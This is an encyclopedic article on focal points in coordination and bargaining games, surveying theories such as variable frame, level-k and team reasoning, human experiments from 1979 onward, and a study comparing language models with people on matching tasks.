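With an odd number of options, the players can keep moving to ones that neither has tried. Each miss uses up two options, so if they keep missing, a single untried one eventually remains. With an even number, they may run out of untried options without ever being left with just one. However many options there are, the players can keep the average below three rounds by tossing coins. After a first miss, each player tosses a coin between their own first choice and their partner's, which gives them a 50% chance of matching in every later round. With m options, the average is then 1 + 2(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m rounds, or 2.98 for a hundred options.

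Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, found a problem in the two-button case. Once Ann and Bob have matched, they will keep matching if both repeat the same button or if both alternate between the two. The plans are equally good, but if Ann repeats while Bob alternates, they will miss. So they need a convention about how to continue before their precedent is of any use. The problem disappears with three buttons, because "the other one" no longer refers to a single button and repeating is the only plan they can both identify. Even a unique best plan may not be enough for real people. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports that players did not always find it, and that irrelevant information and complicated tasks made it harder to find.

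Letting the players learn from each other's behaviour doesn't help either. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict one another correctly, as long as each began by giving a positive probability to what the other would actually do. Goyal and Janssen replied that there are uncountably many ways to play a game that never ends, and nobody can give a positive probability to more than a countable number of them. So two players whose initial beliefs include each other's plans must already share a sense of which plans are normal.

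Something similar applies to large populations, where people keep meeting strangers. Sugden goes back to the dropped calls and supposes that at first nobody in town pays attention to who made the call. Calling back is the better choice whenever fewer than half the people do it, so the share who call back settles at a half, and half the calls resume. Then people start to notice who called whom. If by chance callers have been calling back slightly more often than the people they called, anyone who received a call does better to wait. That gives callers more reason to call back, and the difference grows until callers always call back and the people they called always wait. But this happens only if people spot the initial pattern, and Sugden points out that they would hardly notice a tendency for callers to call back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and to wait on other days. So a convention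 that starts by chance will probably be one that people already find salient.

### Frames and labels

The economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory in the early 1990s to explain how people with different perceptions settle on the same option. A frame is the set of attributes, such as colour or shape, that a person has in mind when looking at the options. According to *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997), people play the game rationally, but their perception determines which game they play.

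Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, give the example of a row of bottles, of which one has the shape of a hock bottle and the others the shape of a claret bottle. Two players win if they choose the same bottle. A player who notices shape can choose the hock bottle, pick any claret bottle, or pick any bottle at all. With five bottles, the chances of a match are:

| | Hock bottle | Any claret bottle | Any bottle |
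|---|---|---|---|
| **Hock bottle** | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **Any claret bottle** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| **Any bottle** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In the ordinary payoff table, choosing the same bottle gives five equally good equilibria, one for each bottle. Bacharach's model has three equilibria in which players don't deliberately mix options, worth 1, 1/4 and 1/5. He assumed that players choose the payoff-dominant one, the hock bottle. If every bottle also has its own colour, players would do just as well by all choosing the green one. Bacharach excluded such solutions by also requiring players to treat groups of the same size within a classification alike. Players then have no reason to choose the green bottle over the blue one, but they can still choose the hock bottle because it is the only one of its shape.

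This is close to Gauthier's proposal, and Gilbert's reply to him applies here too. A player who notices the hock bottle should choose it only if the other player will. Payoff dominance assumes that both will choose the best equilibrium but doesn't explain why, and Bacharach and Stahl acknowledge that nobody had found a compelling argument for it.

The theory's more original prediction is about attributes that only some people notice. Suppose there are ten mugs, two red and eight white, and one of the white mugs has a small chip. Everyone notices the red pair, and a fraction v of people also notice the chip. Which mug should someone who notices both choose?

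- If the rule for such people is to choose the chipped mug, they match whenever their partner has noticed the chip too, which has probability v.
- If the rule is to pick a red mug, they match with probability 1/2. Their partner will also pick a red mug, whether or not they have seen the chip.

The chipped mug is the better choice when v is above 1/2, the red pair is better when v is below 1/2, and they do equally well at exactly 1/2. A unique feature can therefore be a poor focal point if too few people notice it. A player who misses the chip can't make this comparison, because wondering whether others have noticed the chip requires having noticed it. Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment supported the prediction that people trade off the size of a group of objects against the chance that their partner has noticed it.

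The same arithmetic explains how an option can stand out by being worse. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, consider four objects. Two players get $12 each if they both choose the same one of the first three, and a different amount, x, if they both choose the fourth. Nothing else distinguishes the objects. If the players pick at random among the first three, they match one time in three and average $4 each, so they should choose the fourth whenever x is more than $4, even if it is only $5.

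Sometimes no option is unique. If two of the four objects are round and two are square, and all pay the same, players can do better than chance only if they already agree on which shape ranks higher. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call such a shared ranking a meta-norm and assume that players have one, without explaining where it comes from. Aharon and colleagues similarly conclude that players with different ideas of salience can still agree on an option if it is the only one in a class of its own. If several options are each in a class of their own, players also need to rank those classes the same way.

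Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, separates the game itself from each player's private description of it. A partly random process produces the labels in a player's description, and two people from the same culture tend to have similar labels. Each player follows a rule that picks a label for every description they might have. Sugden asks which rule would be best for the players collectively, rather than what one player should do given the other's choice.

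This can change the answer for the mugs. Suppose the best rule is the one that gives two randomly chosen people the highest chance of a match, before anyone knows who will notice the chip. If everybody picks a red mug, that chance is 1/2. If those who notice the chip choose the chipped mug and the rest pick a red one, the chance is v² + (1 − v)²/2, which exceeds 1/2 only when v is above 2/3. When v is 0.6, people who notice the chip match 60 per cent of the time, but everyone else matches only 20 per cent of the time. The average is 44 per cent, so the group would do better to ignore the chip.

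Labels can belong to players as well as options. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, suggest that if the players in the battle of the sexes are called King and Duke, their shared knowledge of rank may point them to the equilibrium the King prefers.

### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

By the mid-1990s there were two ways to answer Gilbert, either by giving Sally a belief about what Joe is likely to do or by changing the question she asks.

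Level-k reasoning supplies the belief. It starts with a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Sally can now finish her reasoning. If she thinks an unreflective Joe would be even slightly more likely to press red than any other colour, she should press red. A player who expects Joe to have reasoned this far should press red too.

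This works only if level-0 players favour some option. If they pick each of the five bottles with equal probability, every bottle is an equally good reply, and nobody at any level has reason to prefer the hock bottle. Bacharach and Stahl therefore combined level-k reasoning with frames. Their level-0 player picks a shape at random and then a bottle of that shape, which gives the hock bottle a probability of 1/2 and each claret bottle 1/8. If only half of level-0 players notice shape and the rest pick any bottle at random, the hock bottle's probability is still 0.35, against about 0.16 for each of the others. A level-1 player who notices shape will therefore choose the hock bottle.

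The theory develops Lewis's last resort in detail, and it has the feature that disturbed Gilbert. Everyone above level 0 believes their partner thinks less deeply than they do. If two level-1 players meet, both are wrong about each other, even though they coordinate.

Sugden proposed in 1991 that players in a coordination game think of themselves as a team. In team reasoning, Sally asks which rule would be best for her and Joe if they both followed it, and then does her part, instead of asking what she should do given what Joe will do. "Press the colour from the radio report" frees them for certain, while "press any colour" frees them one time in four. If she finds no other rule as good as the first, she presses red without having to predict Joe's choice. Team reasoning also supplies the argument for payoff dominance that Bacharach's theory lacks, since two people who ask what is best for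 both of them will choose the best equilibrium.

Team reasoning requires a different idea of rationality, which Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, call a departure from individualistic choice theory. It also doesn't fully answer Gilbert's objection. She granted that people would solve more problems if they all followed a maxim of choosing the salient option, but denied that every rational person must follow it. Sally still needs some reason to think that Joe is also reasoning as a member of the team. And as Goyal and Janssen showed with repeating and alternating, team reasoning selects a rule only if that rule is better than all the others.

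In many tasks the two theories lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different choices when the option that stands out is one that few people like. Suppose two people must name the same dish from a menu of three popular desserts and boiled cabbage. When people name the dish they want, 31 per cent choose each dessert and 7 per cent choose the cabbage. Nobody knows of any reason to single out one of the desserts.

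A level-1 player expects the partner to name whichever dish they like. Each dessert then has a 0.31 probability of matching and the cabbage 0.07, so the player names a dessert. A level-2 player expects the partner to have done the same and also names a dessert. Two such players will match about a third of the time. Team reasoners compare "name a dessert" with "name the odd one out", which always succeeds, so they both name the cabbage.

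The contrast depends on what level-0 players do. If they first choose between "dessert" and "cabbage" at random, as in Bacharach and Stahl's version, half of them will name the cabbage, so level-1 players will name it too. A test of the two theories therefore needs a comparison group with no reason to match. Bardsley and colleagues compared the theories in two experiments, and the results favored a different theory in each.

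## Experiments in which interests agree, from 1994

Schelling did not compare his subjects with people who had no reason to match. In 1994 three British economists published experiments that included this comparison. Later researchers adapted their design to study which features make an option stand out and how players reason about one another. In 2026 a team used it to compare people with language models.

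### Picking and matching

In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked two groups the same open-ended questions. Members of one group could answer however they liked. The experimenters paired each member of the other group at random with someone in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and rewarded them for matching that partner's answers. Geurts's *Common salience* (2015) reproduces the instructions and the most common answers to four of the questions. The percentages are consistent with groups of 88 and 90 people.

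| Question | People who simply picked | People trying to match | Index, picking | Index, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14%, daisy 10%, tulip 9% | Rose 67%, daisy 13%, daffodil 7% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7%, 1968 6% | 1990 61%, 2000 11%, 1969 6% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Any colour | Blue 39%, red 33%, green 13% | Red 59%, blue 28% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
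| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10%, 10 6%, 1 5% | 1 40%, 7 14%, 10 13%, 2 11% | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The last two columns give the coordination index for groups of those sizes. They include only the answers in the table, so the full index could be up to 0.04 higher.

People agreed more often on every question when they were trying to match, and the improvement was largest for years. Two people trying to match would have named the same year more than a third of the time, compared with hardly ever for two who simply picked one. The improvement was smallest for colours, because so many people like blue or red that they often agreed without trying.

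Habit can't explain these differences. Only 4 of the 88 pickers wrote the number 1, compared with 36 of the 90 people who were trying to match. Schelling's informal poll in New Haven also found that two-fifths chose 1, so the experiment supports his result on this question.

The leading answer also changed on three of the four questions. Many of the pickers were probably students born around 1971, while 1990 seems to have been the year of the experiment. A birth year has a personal meaning that a stranger doesn't share, but everybody in the room knew the current year. Similarly, more people pick 7 than 1 when they have no reason to match, but 1 is easier to match on because counting starts there.

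Isoni and colleagues report that other experimenters have widely replicated these findings. But some labels help much less than others. In one experiment they describe, two players won $5 each if both chose X or both chose Y. Seventy-six per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would have matched 64 per cent of the time, only a little more than the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

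### Primary, secondary and Schelling salience

Mehta and colleagues separated three reasons for giving an answer. An answer has primary salience for somebody if it comes to mind when they have no reason to match anyone. It has secondary salience if they choose it because they expect it to come to their partner's mind, which is level-1 reasoning. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would produce a match when both players use it, which is close to team reasoning. "Write the smallest number" is such a rule because only one positive whole number fits it, whereas "Write a lucky number" fails because people disagree about which numbers are lucky.

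The answers in the table allow a rough test of secondary salience. A player guided by it expects their partner to answer like the pickers. If that player knew exactly what the pickers wrote, they should write 7, which would match 11 per cent of the time, rather than 1, which would match only 5 per cent. They should also choose blue (39 per cent) over red (33 per cent), and 1971 over 1990. But the leading answers among players trying to match were 1, red and 1990. The flower question doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the rose was also the pickers' favourite.

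The test is rough because the players weren't shown what the pickers had written. Blue led red by only five people, so a player could easily have believed that red was more popular and chosen it for its supposed secondary salience. Finding out whether players did this would require a third group to guess what the pickers had chosen, and no experiment included such a group until sixteen years later.

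Schelling salience has its own difficulty, because a player who knows that the task calls for a rule still has to work out which rule the partner has in mind. If all 90 people had followed the same rule, the index would have been 1, but for numbers it was about 0.2. Apart from 1, the numbers 7, 10 and 2 each attracted more than a tenth of the group, and a player could have a reason to pick any of them. Geurts suggests that people look for the feature both players are most likely to have noticed, and that they may not notice it themselves until they start looking for something to share.

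### Closeness, accession and equality

Words such as "rose" and "red" have so many associations that it's hard to tell which association a player used. In a second paper in 1994, the same three economists used plain diagrams instead. Players assigned each circle on a page to one of the squares, and a pair succeeded if their assignments matched. With two squares and six circles there are 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, so two people assigning circles at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of success.

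The economists expected players to use a few simple rules. Closeness assigns each circle to the nearest square. Accession assigns circles that look connected, such as those in a cluster, to the same square. Equality gives each square the same number of circles. Accession comes from the philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1740 how people come to agree about who owns what. He observed that the owner of a garden also gets its fruit, and thought such rules owed much to the way the imagination links one thing with another.

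An experimenter can test for these rules by changing one part of a diagram at a time. If players use closeness, moving a circle from one side of the page to the other should change which square they assign it to. The experimenter can also draw diagrams in which two rules give different answers. If four circles all lie near the left square, players who use closeness would assign all four to that square, while players who use equality would assign two to each.

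Two players who both want an equal split in such a diagram still need another rule for choosing one, because there are six ways to pick which two circles go to the left. Closeness alone determines the whole assignment unless a circle lies exactly halfway between the squares. Equality therefore works best in combination with closeness, for instance when two of the circles are visibly further to the right than the others.

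The results generally supported the economists' hypotheses about what makes an assignment salient. They are better evidence of which rules people use than of how people reason, since someone with no partner might also assign a circle to the nearest square out of tidiness. But the experiment did show that people can find a focal point among shapes with no history or personal meaning. Researchers later used the same kind of diagram to study bargaining, by giving the squares to the players and making the circles worth money.

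### Rarity against noticeability

Schelling considered uniqueness essential, but variable frame theory predicts that players will pass over a unique object if too few people notice what makes it unique. Bacharach and Bernasconi tested this in 1997 with matching games in which players chose from a set of pictured objects that differed in both obvious and easily missed ways.

In the earlier example of the ten mugs, the chipped mug was a better choice than the red pair only if more than half of people noticed the chip. For a group of r similar objects the threshold is 1/r, so with four red mugs it would fall to a quarter. If one object is obviously unique, a subtly odd one is never a better choice.

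Players traded off rarity against noticeability, as the theory predicts. This makes it hard to list salient features that apply everywhere, because the best choice depends on what other people are likely to notice, which may vary between groups.

The theory also requires players to estimate how many others have noticed an oddity, which is difficult. Somebody who has just spotted a chip in a mug may find it hard to imagine missing it. If they believe that 70 per cent of people have seen the chip when only 40 per cent have, they will choose the chipped mug and match 40 per cent of the time, although picking one of two red mugs would have given them 50. Unless experimenters separately measure how many people notice an oddity, they can make the theory fit almost any result by assuming a suitable number.

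### The Amsterdam and Nottingham tasks

Bardsley and colleagues added the missing third group in 2010. They ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, each with 14 sets of options. According to Aharon and colleagues, who reused the data, around 50 people took part. Each option carried a number of points, and the instructions took three forms:

- Pick: choose an option and earn its points.
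- Guess: say what another participant chose, and earn the points if you are right.
- Coordinate: choose the same option as your partner, and you both earn the points.

Comparing coordinators with guessers can separate the two main theories. Bardsley and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchy theory, a relative of level-k reasoning, under which coordinators should give much the same answers as guessers. Under team reasoning, coordinators should instead choose an odd one out over the popular options whenever it offers a surer match.

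These are the average scores on the normalised index, on which random choice scores 1:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, guessers agreed with one another only a little more often than chance, so people had no clear shared idea of what others would like. Coordinators agreed much more often, so they must have used something other than guesses about taste. Aharon and colleagues had a language model sort the options by the features that made them stand out. Pickers and guessers in Amsterdam had favoured extremes, such as the largest or smallest item, while coordinators more often chose the one option that lacked a property the others had. Team reasoning predicts that people will choose the odd one out, and Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for that theory in Amsterdam.

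The Nottingham results favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. Guessers agreed nearly as well as coordinators, and the options help to explain why. One list consisted of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Both groups preferred Florida, even though Ontario is the only one outside the United States. Guessers scored 2.77 and coordinators 2.88. Another list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money, even though "win nothing" is the odd one out. Guessers scored 3.58 out of a possible 5 on this list, and coordinators scored 4.33.

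One difference between the two sets of tasks was how easily people could tell what others would want. The Nottingham lists often included something with wide appeal, and people could match by choosing it. In Amsterdam, others' preferences were harder to guess, and people turned to the structure of the list. Bardsley and colleagues also gave their participants questionnaires, and concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. If they are right, the same person might use level-k reasoning on one occasion and team reasoning on another, and experimental evidence for one does not rule out the other.

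The two experiments used different people as well as different lists, so the participants might explain part of the contrast. The Florida result also isn't clear evidence against team reasoning, since both players could follow the rule "choose the place most people would like to visit". A team reasoner who suspected that their partner was guessing would have an extra reason to follow it.

People can coordinate better without a list of options. In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) had some people play 16 matching games with fixed lists and others play the same games without lists. For car manufacturers, one group chose from Honda, Mercedes, Ford, Ferrari and BMW, while the other could name any manufacturer. Random choices would match far less often without a list, but people matched more often, because they applied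 different rules. The list may have distracted them with features of its own, such as a first item and a single maker of sports cars. Without a list, people rely on whatever comes to mind first in the whole category, which may be more widely shared.

### Who the other player is

One Nottingham list contained the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most guessers chose 2000, but the pickers' favourite was 1981. Aharon and colleagues suspect that 1981 was connected with events in the city or its sports teams. Some pickers may also have chosen their birth year, which probably explains the choice of 1971 in the earlier experiment. The guessers seem to have realised that 2000 would stand out to people who didn't share their associations.

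People find it harder to coordinate when their partner comes from another country. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-Dependent Strategies in Coordination Games*, ran online experiments with more than a thousand people, most of them living in India or the United States. Each pair played a game with three equilibria. Two gave one player much more than the other, and the third gave both the same amount but a slightly smaller total. Participants in India chose the unequal equilibria significantly more often than those in the United States, who were more inclined to choose the equal one. Participants in India also responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted them to play unequally.

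Participants predicted the choices of people from their own country more accurately than those of people from the other country. They also matched more often and earned more with partners from their own country. Each group had a workable way of playing, and much of the difficulty came from pairing people across countries.

This game isolates salience less well than a choice of flowers does, because the players' interests partly conflict and the two populations may feel differently about unequal pay. Such feelings would matter less if everyone could predict them, but people made errors in prediction, which suggests that they relied on expectations formed at home. Other experiments, with words as labels, have found that how much people rely on a word's frequency depends on which country they believe the other players live in.

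In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) found that 308 officer candidates in the Swiss Army did not consistently coordinate better with partners they knew better. Each candidate received a booklet with a photograph of their partner, who was either a classmate they had lived and trained with for four weeks or somebody they had probably never met. A match was worth 30 Swiss francs, about $30, if the experimenters drew that booklet and that task for payment.

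The candidates first had to name a number, a year and a Swiss town, and they did far better than chance on all three. In the first of two rounds, 63 per cent of both groups named Bern, the capital and the place where they were training. For the year, the average chance of matching in that round was 43 per cent among classmates and 24 per cent among strangers, but the difference disappeared in the second round.

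Another task was to choose one of three slices of a pie, one of them white and at the bottom. Strangers had a 52 per cent chance of matching in the first round, but classmates had only a 40 per cent chance, not far above the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Perhaps classmates tried to use what they knew about each other, and so paid less attention to the obvious slice.

Gächter and colleagues' measure of success may hide some of the advantages of friendship. They compared each person's answer with those of others in the same treatment, leaving out the actual partner. If two friends from Lugano both wrote "Lugano" because each knew where the other came from, they would have matched but counted as failing. The results therefore show how closeness affects the use of focal points that a whole group shares, but can't show how often two friends find a private one.

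In two further pies, players earned less for matching on the white slice than for matching on the other slices. Coordination fell to about the level of chance among both classmates and strangers. Earlier experiments had found that even small penalties have this effect, which is hard to reconcile with team reasoning. If the other two slices pay the same and players choose between them at random, they match half the time, so both players do better by choosing white as long as it pays more than half as much as either of the others. Many people seem to choose the higher payoff, or expect their partner to, without making this calculation.

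### Language models as players

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham tasks to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven whose weights anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The instructions to pick, guess or coordinate were close to the human versions, except that the models' partner was another language model.

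| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| **Llama models** | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| **Qwen models** | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models in each of the last two rows come from a single family, which helps them because related models tend to give the same answers. When all seven models were pooled, people did clearly better than the models on Nottingham's guessing and coordinating tasks.

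Models outscored people by the widest margin when merely picking an answer, with no instruction to coordinate. This makes their high scores less impressive, because a model that keeps giving the same answer will agree with itself whether or not it has a reason to. The instruction to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but it raised the Llama models' scores by less than 0.3 and the Qwen models' by about 0.15. Most of the models' agreement therefore reflects a habit of giving the same answer, which the picking group was included to detect.

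Some of the models' habits were poor guides to what people would choose. Models tended to name whichever of the five places came first in the list. On the prizes, they most often chose chocolate, and scored slightly lower when coordinating (2.71) than when picking (2.80). Many chose 1979 from the list of years because it was the only prime number, a rule that would work for two mathematicians but that few people in Nottingham would have thought of.

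More reasoning did not help the gpt-oss models. They have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher settings sometimes lowered their scores. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and still chose the first option listed, which differed between runs because the order of the options varied.

A change to the prompt had more effect. The "culture" version told the model it was in Nottingham with a local partner and asked it to choose what people from there would like. Models given this prompt chose Saturday night from a list of times in nearly every run, as most people had, and scored 4.74 out of 5. The mixed pool's average scores matched or exceeded those of people in both cities. The prompt can also mislead models, as when gpt-oss chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. This comparison with people slightly overstates the prompt's benefit, since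 the prompt supplied facts about the partner that the human participants already knew.

A high score among models doesn't mean that they would choose the same options as people. When the prompt asked for the most distinctive option, models almost always chose Ontario and scored 2.86, about the same as the people who had agreed on Florida, so a model and a person would usually have chosen differently. In a pool that mixed people's answers with those of the larger gpt-oss model, the Nottingham coordination score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The culture prompt reduced this loss to 0.49 in Nottingham, and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

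In the last game that bears on matching, two players divided discs on a board. If both assigned a disc to the same player, that player earned its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues paired the larger gpt-oss model with the recorded choices of university students. Over ten boards, the model earned 29.1 points and its human partners 31.7, compared with 23.8 and 27.6 when people played one another. A program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned 31.7 and its partners 33.9, so the closeness rule from 1994 still works when the players' interests partly conflict. A program that claimed every disc earned 37.5, but its partners lost 11.1. The larger model's partners earned much more than the smaller model's, but extra reasoning again made no consistent difference.

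Models that are similarly good at matching can behave very differently when they have something to gain at the other player's expense. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Their scores on coordination games were all between 0.62 and 0.85, but their rates of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

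## Experiments in which interests conflict, from 1979

Most of Schelling's respondents chose an obvious answer even when it favoured the other player, but they had no money at stake. Starting in 1979, economists ran paid experiments with people who wanted different agreements, and found that there could be a competing focal point, or that a focal point could lose most of its effect.

### Equal tickets or equal money

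Nash proposed in 1950 that the outcome of a negotiation depends only on how much each side values each possible agreement and on what each gets if they fail to agree. This is hard to test because two people may value the same sum of money differently. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 test in which Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs of students to share 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. Nash's theory predicts 30 chips each if people value money in proportion to its amount. Instead, all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each made 40 cents.

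Roth and Malouf's own experiment, from 1979, did not need that proviso. Their players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize, so a player with 40 tickets had a 40 per cent chance. To anyone who weighs risks consistently, 40 tickets are worth 40 per cent as much as a certain win, however they feel about money. Players who failed to agree in time won nothing. According to Nash's theory, players should split the tickets equally, whatever the prizes are and whether or not they know each other's prizes.

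In one of the games the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. An equal split of the tickets gives both players the same chance of winning, while a 75–25 split in favor of the player with the smaller prize gives both the same average winnings, about 94 cents. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 35 more tickets on average than the other player, compared with the 50 more needed to equalize average winnings.

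Knowing both prizes also gives players more arguments, and that alone might have changed the results. An experiment in 1981 tested this by stating the prizes in chips that had a cash value. Some players learned how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. They could argue for equal chips just as others could argue for equal money. Yet Roth and Schoumaker (1982) report in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* that these players split the tickets about equally, so equal chips did not stand out as a solution the way equal money did.

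Roth and Murnighan then studied whose knowledge mattered in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982). One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so equal money meant 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, which gave each player $4 on average. Agreements moved towards equal money when the $5 player knew both prizes, but stayed near a 50–50 split of the tickets when only the $20 player did. The $20 player had no reason to propose equal money, so a standard seems to need somebody who both knows about it and gains from it.

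### How two focal points lead to no deal

Agreements in these experiments clustered around two divisions, one giving the players equal tickets and the other equal expected money, most clearly when the prizes were $20 and $5. Many pairs ran out of time without agreeing, even though any division of the tickets was better for both players than no agreement. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides about the experiments, gives the share of pairs who failed to agree. In half the groups it was common knowledge who knew what, while in the other half players did not know what the other had learned.

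| Who knew both prizes | Failures, with common knowledge | Failures, without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither player** | 14% | 8% |
| **Only the $20 player** | 20% | 17% |
| **Only the $5 player** | 19% | 33% |
| **Both players** | 17% | 26% |

Pairs failed to agree more often overall without common knowledge, but the difference comes entirely from the two rows in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the row with the most failures, a third of the pairs got nothing. The $5 player in that row could justify demanding far more than half the tickets, but the $20 player didn't know the other prize and couldn't tell whether the $5 player knew both. Pairs agreed most often when neither player knew the other's prize, probably because an equal split of the tickets was then the only division that stood out.

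Roth and Schoumaker used a simpler game to show how expectations can produce a deadlock. The prizes are $40 and $10, and each player demands a number of tickets. If the demands add up to more than 100, each player either repeats their demand or accepts the tickets that the other's demand leaves. Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets, which would split the tickets equally, and the $10 player demands 80, which would equalize their expected winnings. Let q be the probability that the other player repeats their demand.

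- The $40 player can accept 20 tickets for certain, or repeat and get 50 with probability 1 − q. Repeating is better when 50(1 − q) is more than 20, so when q is below 0.6.
- The $10 player can accept 50 tickets for certain, or repeat and get 80 with probability 1 − q. Repeating is better when q is below 0.375.

If each player thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the other will stand firm, both will repeat their demands and get nothing. Each makes the right choice given their beliefs, but they expect different focal points to prevail.

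Experience can determine which division people expect. Roth and Schoumaker had 30 students play this game 25 times. For the first 15 games, two of the three groups were unknowingly playing against a computer, which steered one group towards 20–80 and the other towards 50–50. Members of the third group played one another throughout. In the last ten games, everybody played people from their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

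| Earlier experience | $40 player's average tickets | $10 player's average tickets | Failures in 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steered towards 20–80** | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| **Not steered** | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| **Steered towards 50–50** | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

The averages leave out games that ended without agreement. The groups did not drift back together over the ten games, even though they were now playing the same game. Of the 41 agreements in the group steered towards 50–50, 32 were for exactly 50 tickets each. The steered groups also reached agreement more often, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that either standard can sustain itself once people expect it, but with only ten people in each group, it can't show how long such a precedent would last.

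The economist Alvin Roth, who worked on all these experiments, proposed an explanation in a 1985 chapter, *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining*. He suggested that bargainers look for opening positions they have some special reason to hold, and that these positions then serve as focal points. Some pairs settle on one position, some settle on the other, and some compromise between them.

A card game from 1992 shows the same competition when players do not talk. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each and paid £10 for the four aces together. The players had to divide the money by each writing down a claim. If one player held three aces and the other held one, a split in proportion to aces would give them £7.50 and £2.50. According to Isoni and colleagues, who survey this research, 52 per cent of players with three aces claimed £5, 12 per cent claimed £7.50, and 24 per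 cent claimed £6, which is between the equal and proportional shares. Among players with one ace, 48 per cent claimed £5, so at least 17 per cent of random pairs would have received nothing because one player claimed £5 and the other claimed more. When each player held two aces, both ways of dividing the money gave £5, and 95 per cent claimed that amount.

### A ten-cent difference

Labels such as the letters X and Y give a cleaner test of Schelling's idea than equal shares do, because people may like equal shares for their own sake, but few would prefer X to Y. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich ran that test in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Researchers had often assumed that a salient label would still help people coordinate if payoffs differed slightly.

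These experiments began with an unpaid questionnaire in Chicago. Two players would each go to either the Sears Tower, then a world-famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street, and would win about $100 each if they met. In the paid version, people in the same class chose X or Y and won about $5 each if they matched. In every game with unequal payoffs, matching on the salient label gave Player 2 the larger prize and matching on the other label gave it to Player 1, as in the battle of the sexes. *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) gives the results. The last column is the chance that a randomly drawn Player 1 and Player 2 would match.

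| Payoffs | Player 1s choosing the salient label | Player 2s choosing it | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sears or AT&T: $100 each** | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| **$101 and $100** | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| **$110 and $100** | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| **X or Y: $5 each** | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| **$5.10 and $5** | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| **$6 and $5** | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| **$10 and $5** | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players did worse than if they had tossed coins, and their average winnings fell from about $3.18 each to $1.90. They would have lost at most ten cents each by ignoring the difference and all choosing X.

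The reason for the failures changed as the difference grew. At ten cents, most people chose the label that favoured the other player (78 per cent of Player 1s chose X and 72 per cent of Player 2s chose Y). At $1 and $5, most chose the label that favoured themselves.

Part of the effect may come from how the experimenters presented the choice. In the unequal games, the answer sheet printed both players' payoffs beside each letter, according to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's web appendix. That would have drawn attention to the money just as people were choosing. X was also a fairly weak label. But the Sears Tower was a strong one, and a 1 per cent difference in payoffs still cut the match rate from 82 per cent to about chance, at least in an unpaid questionnaire.

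### The level-k explanation

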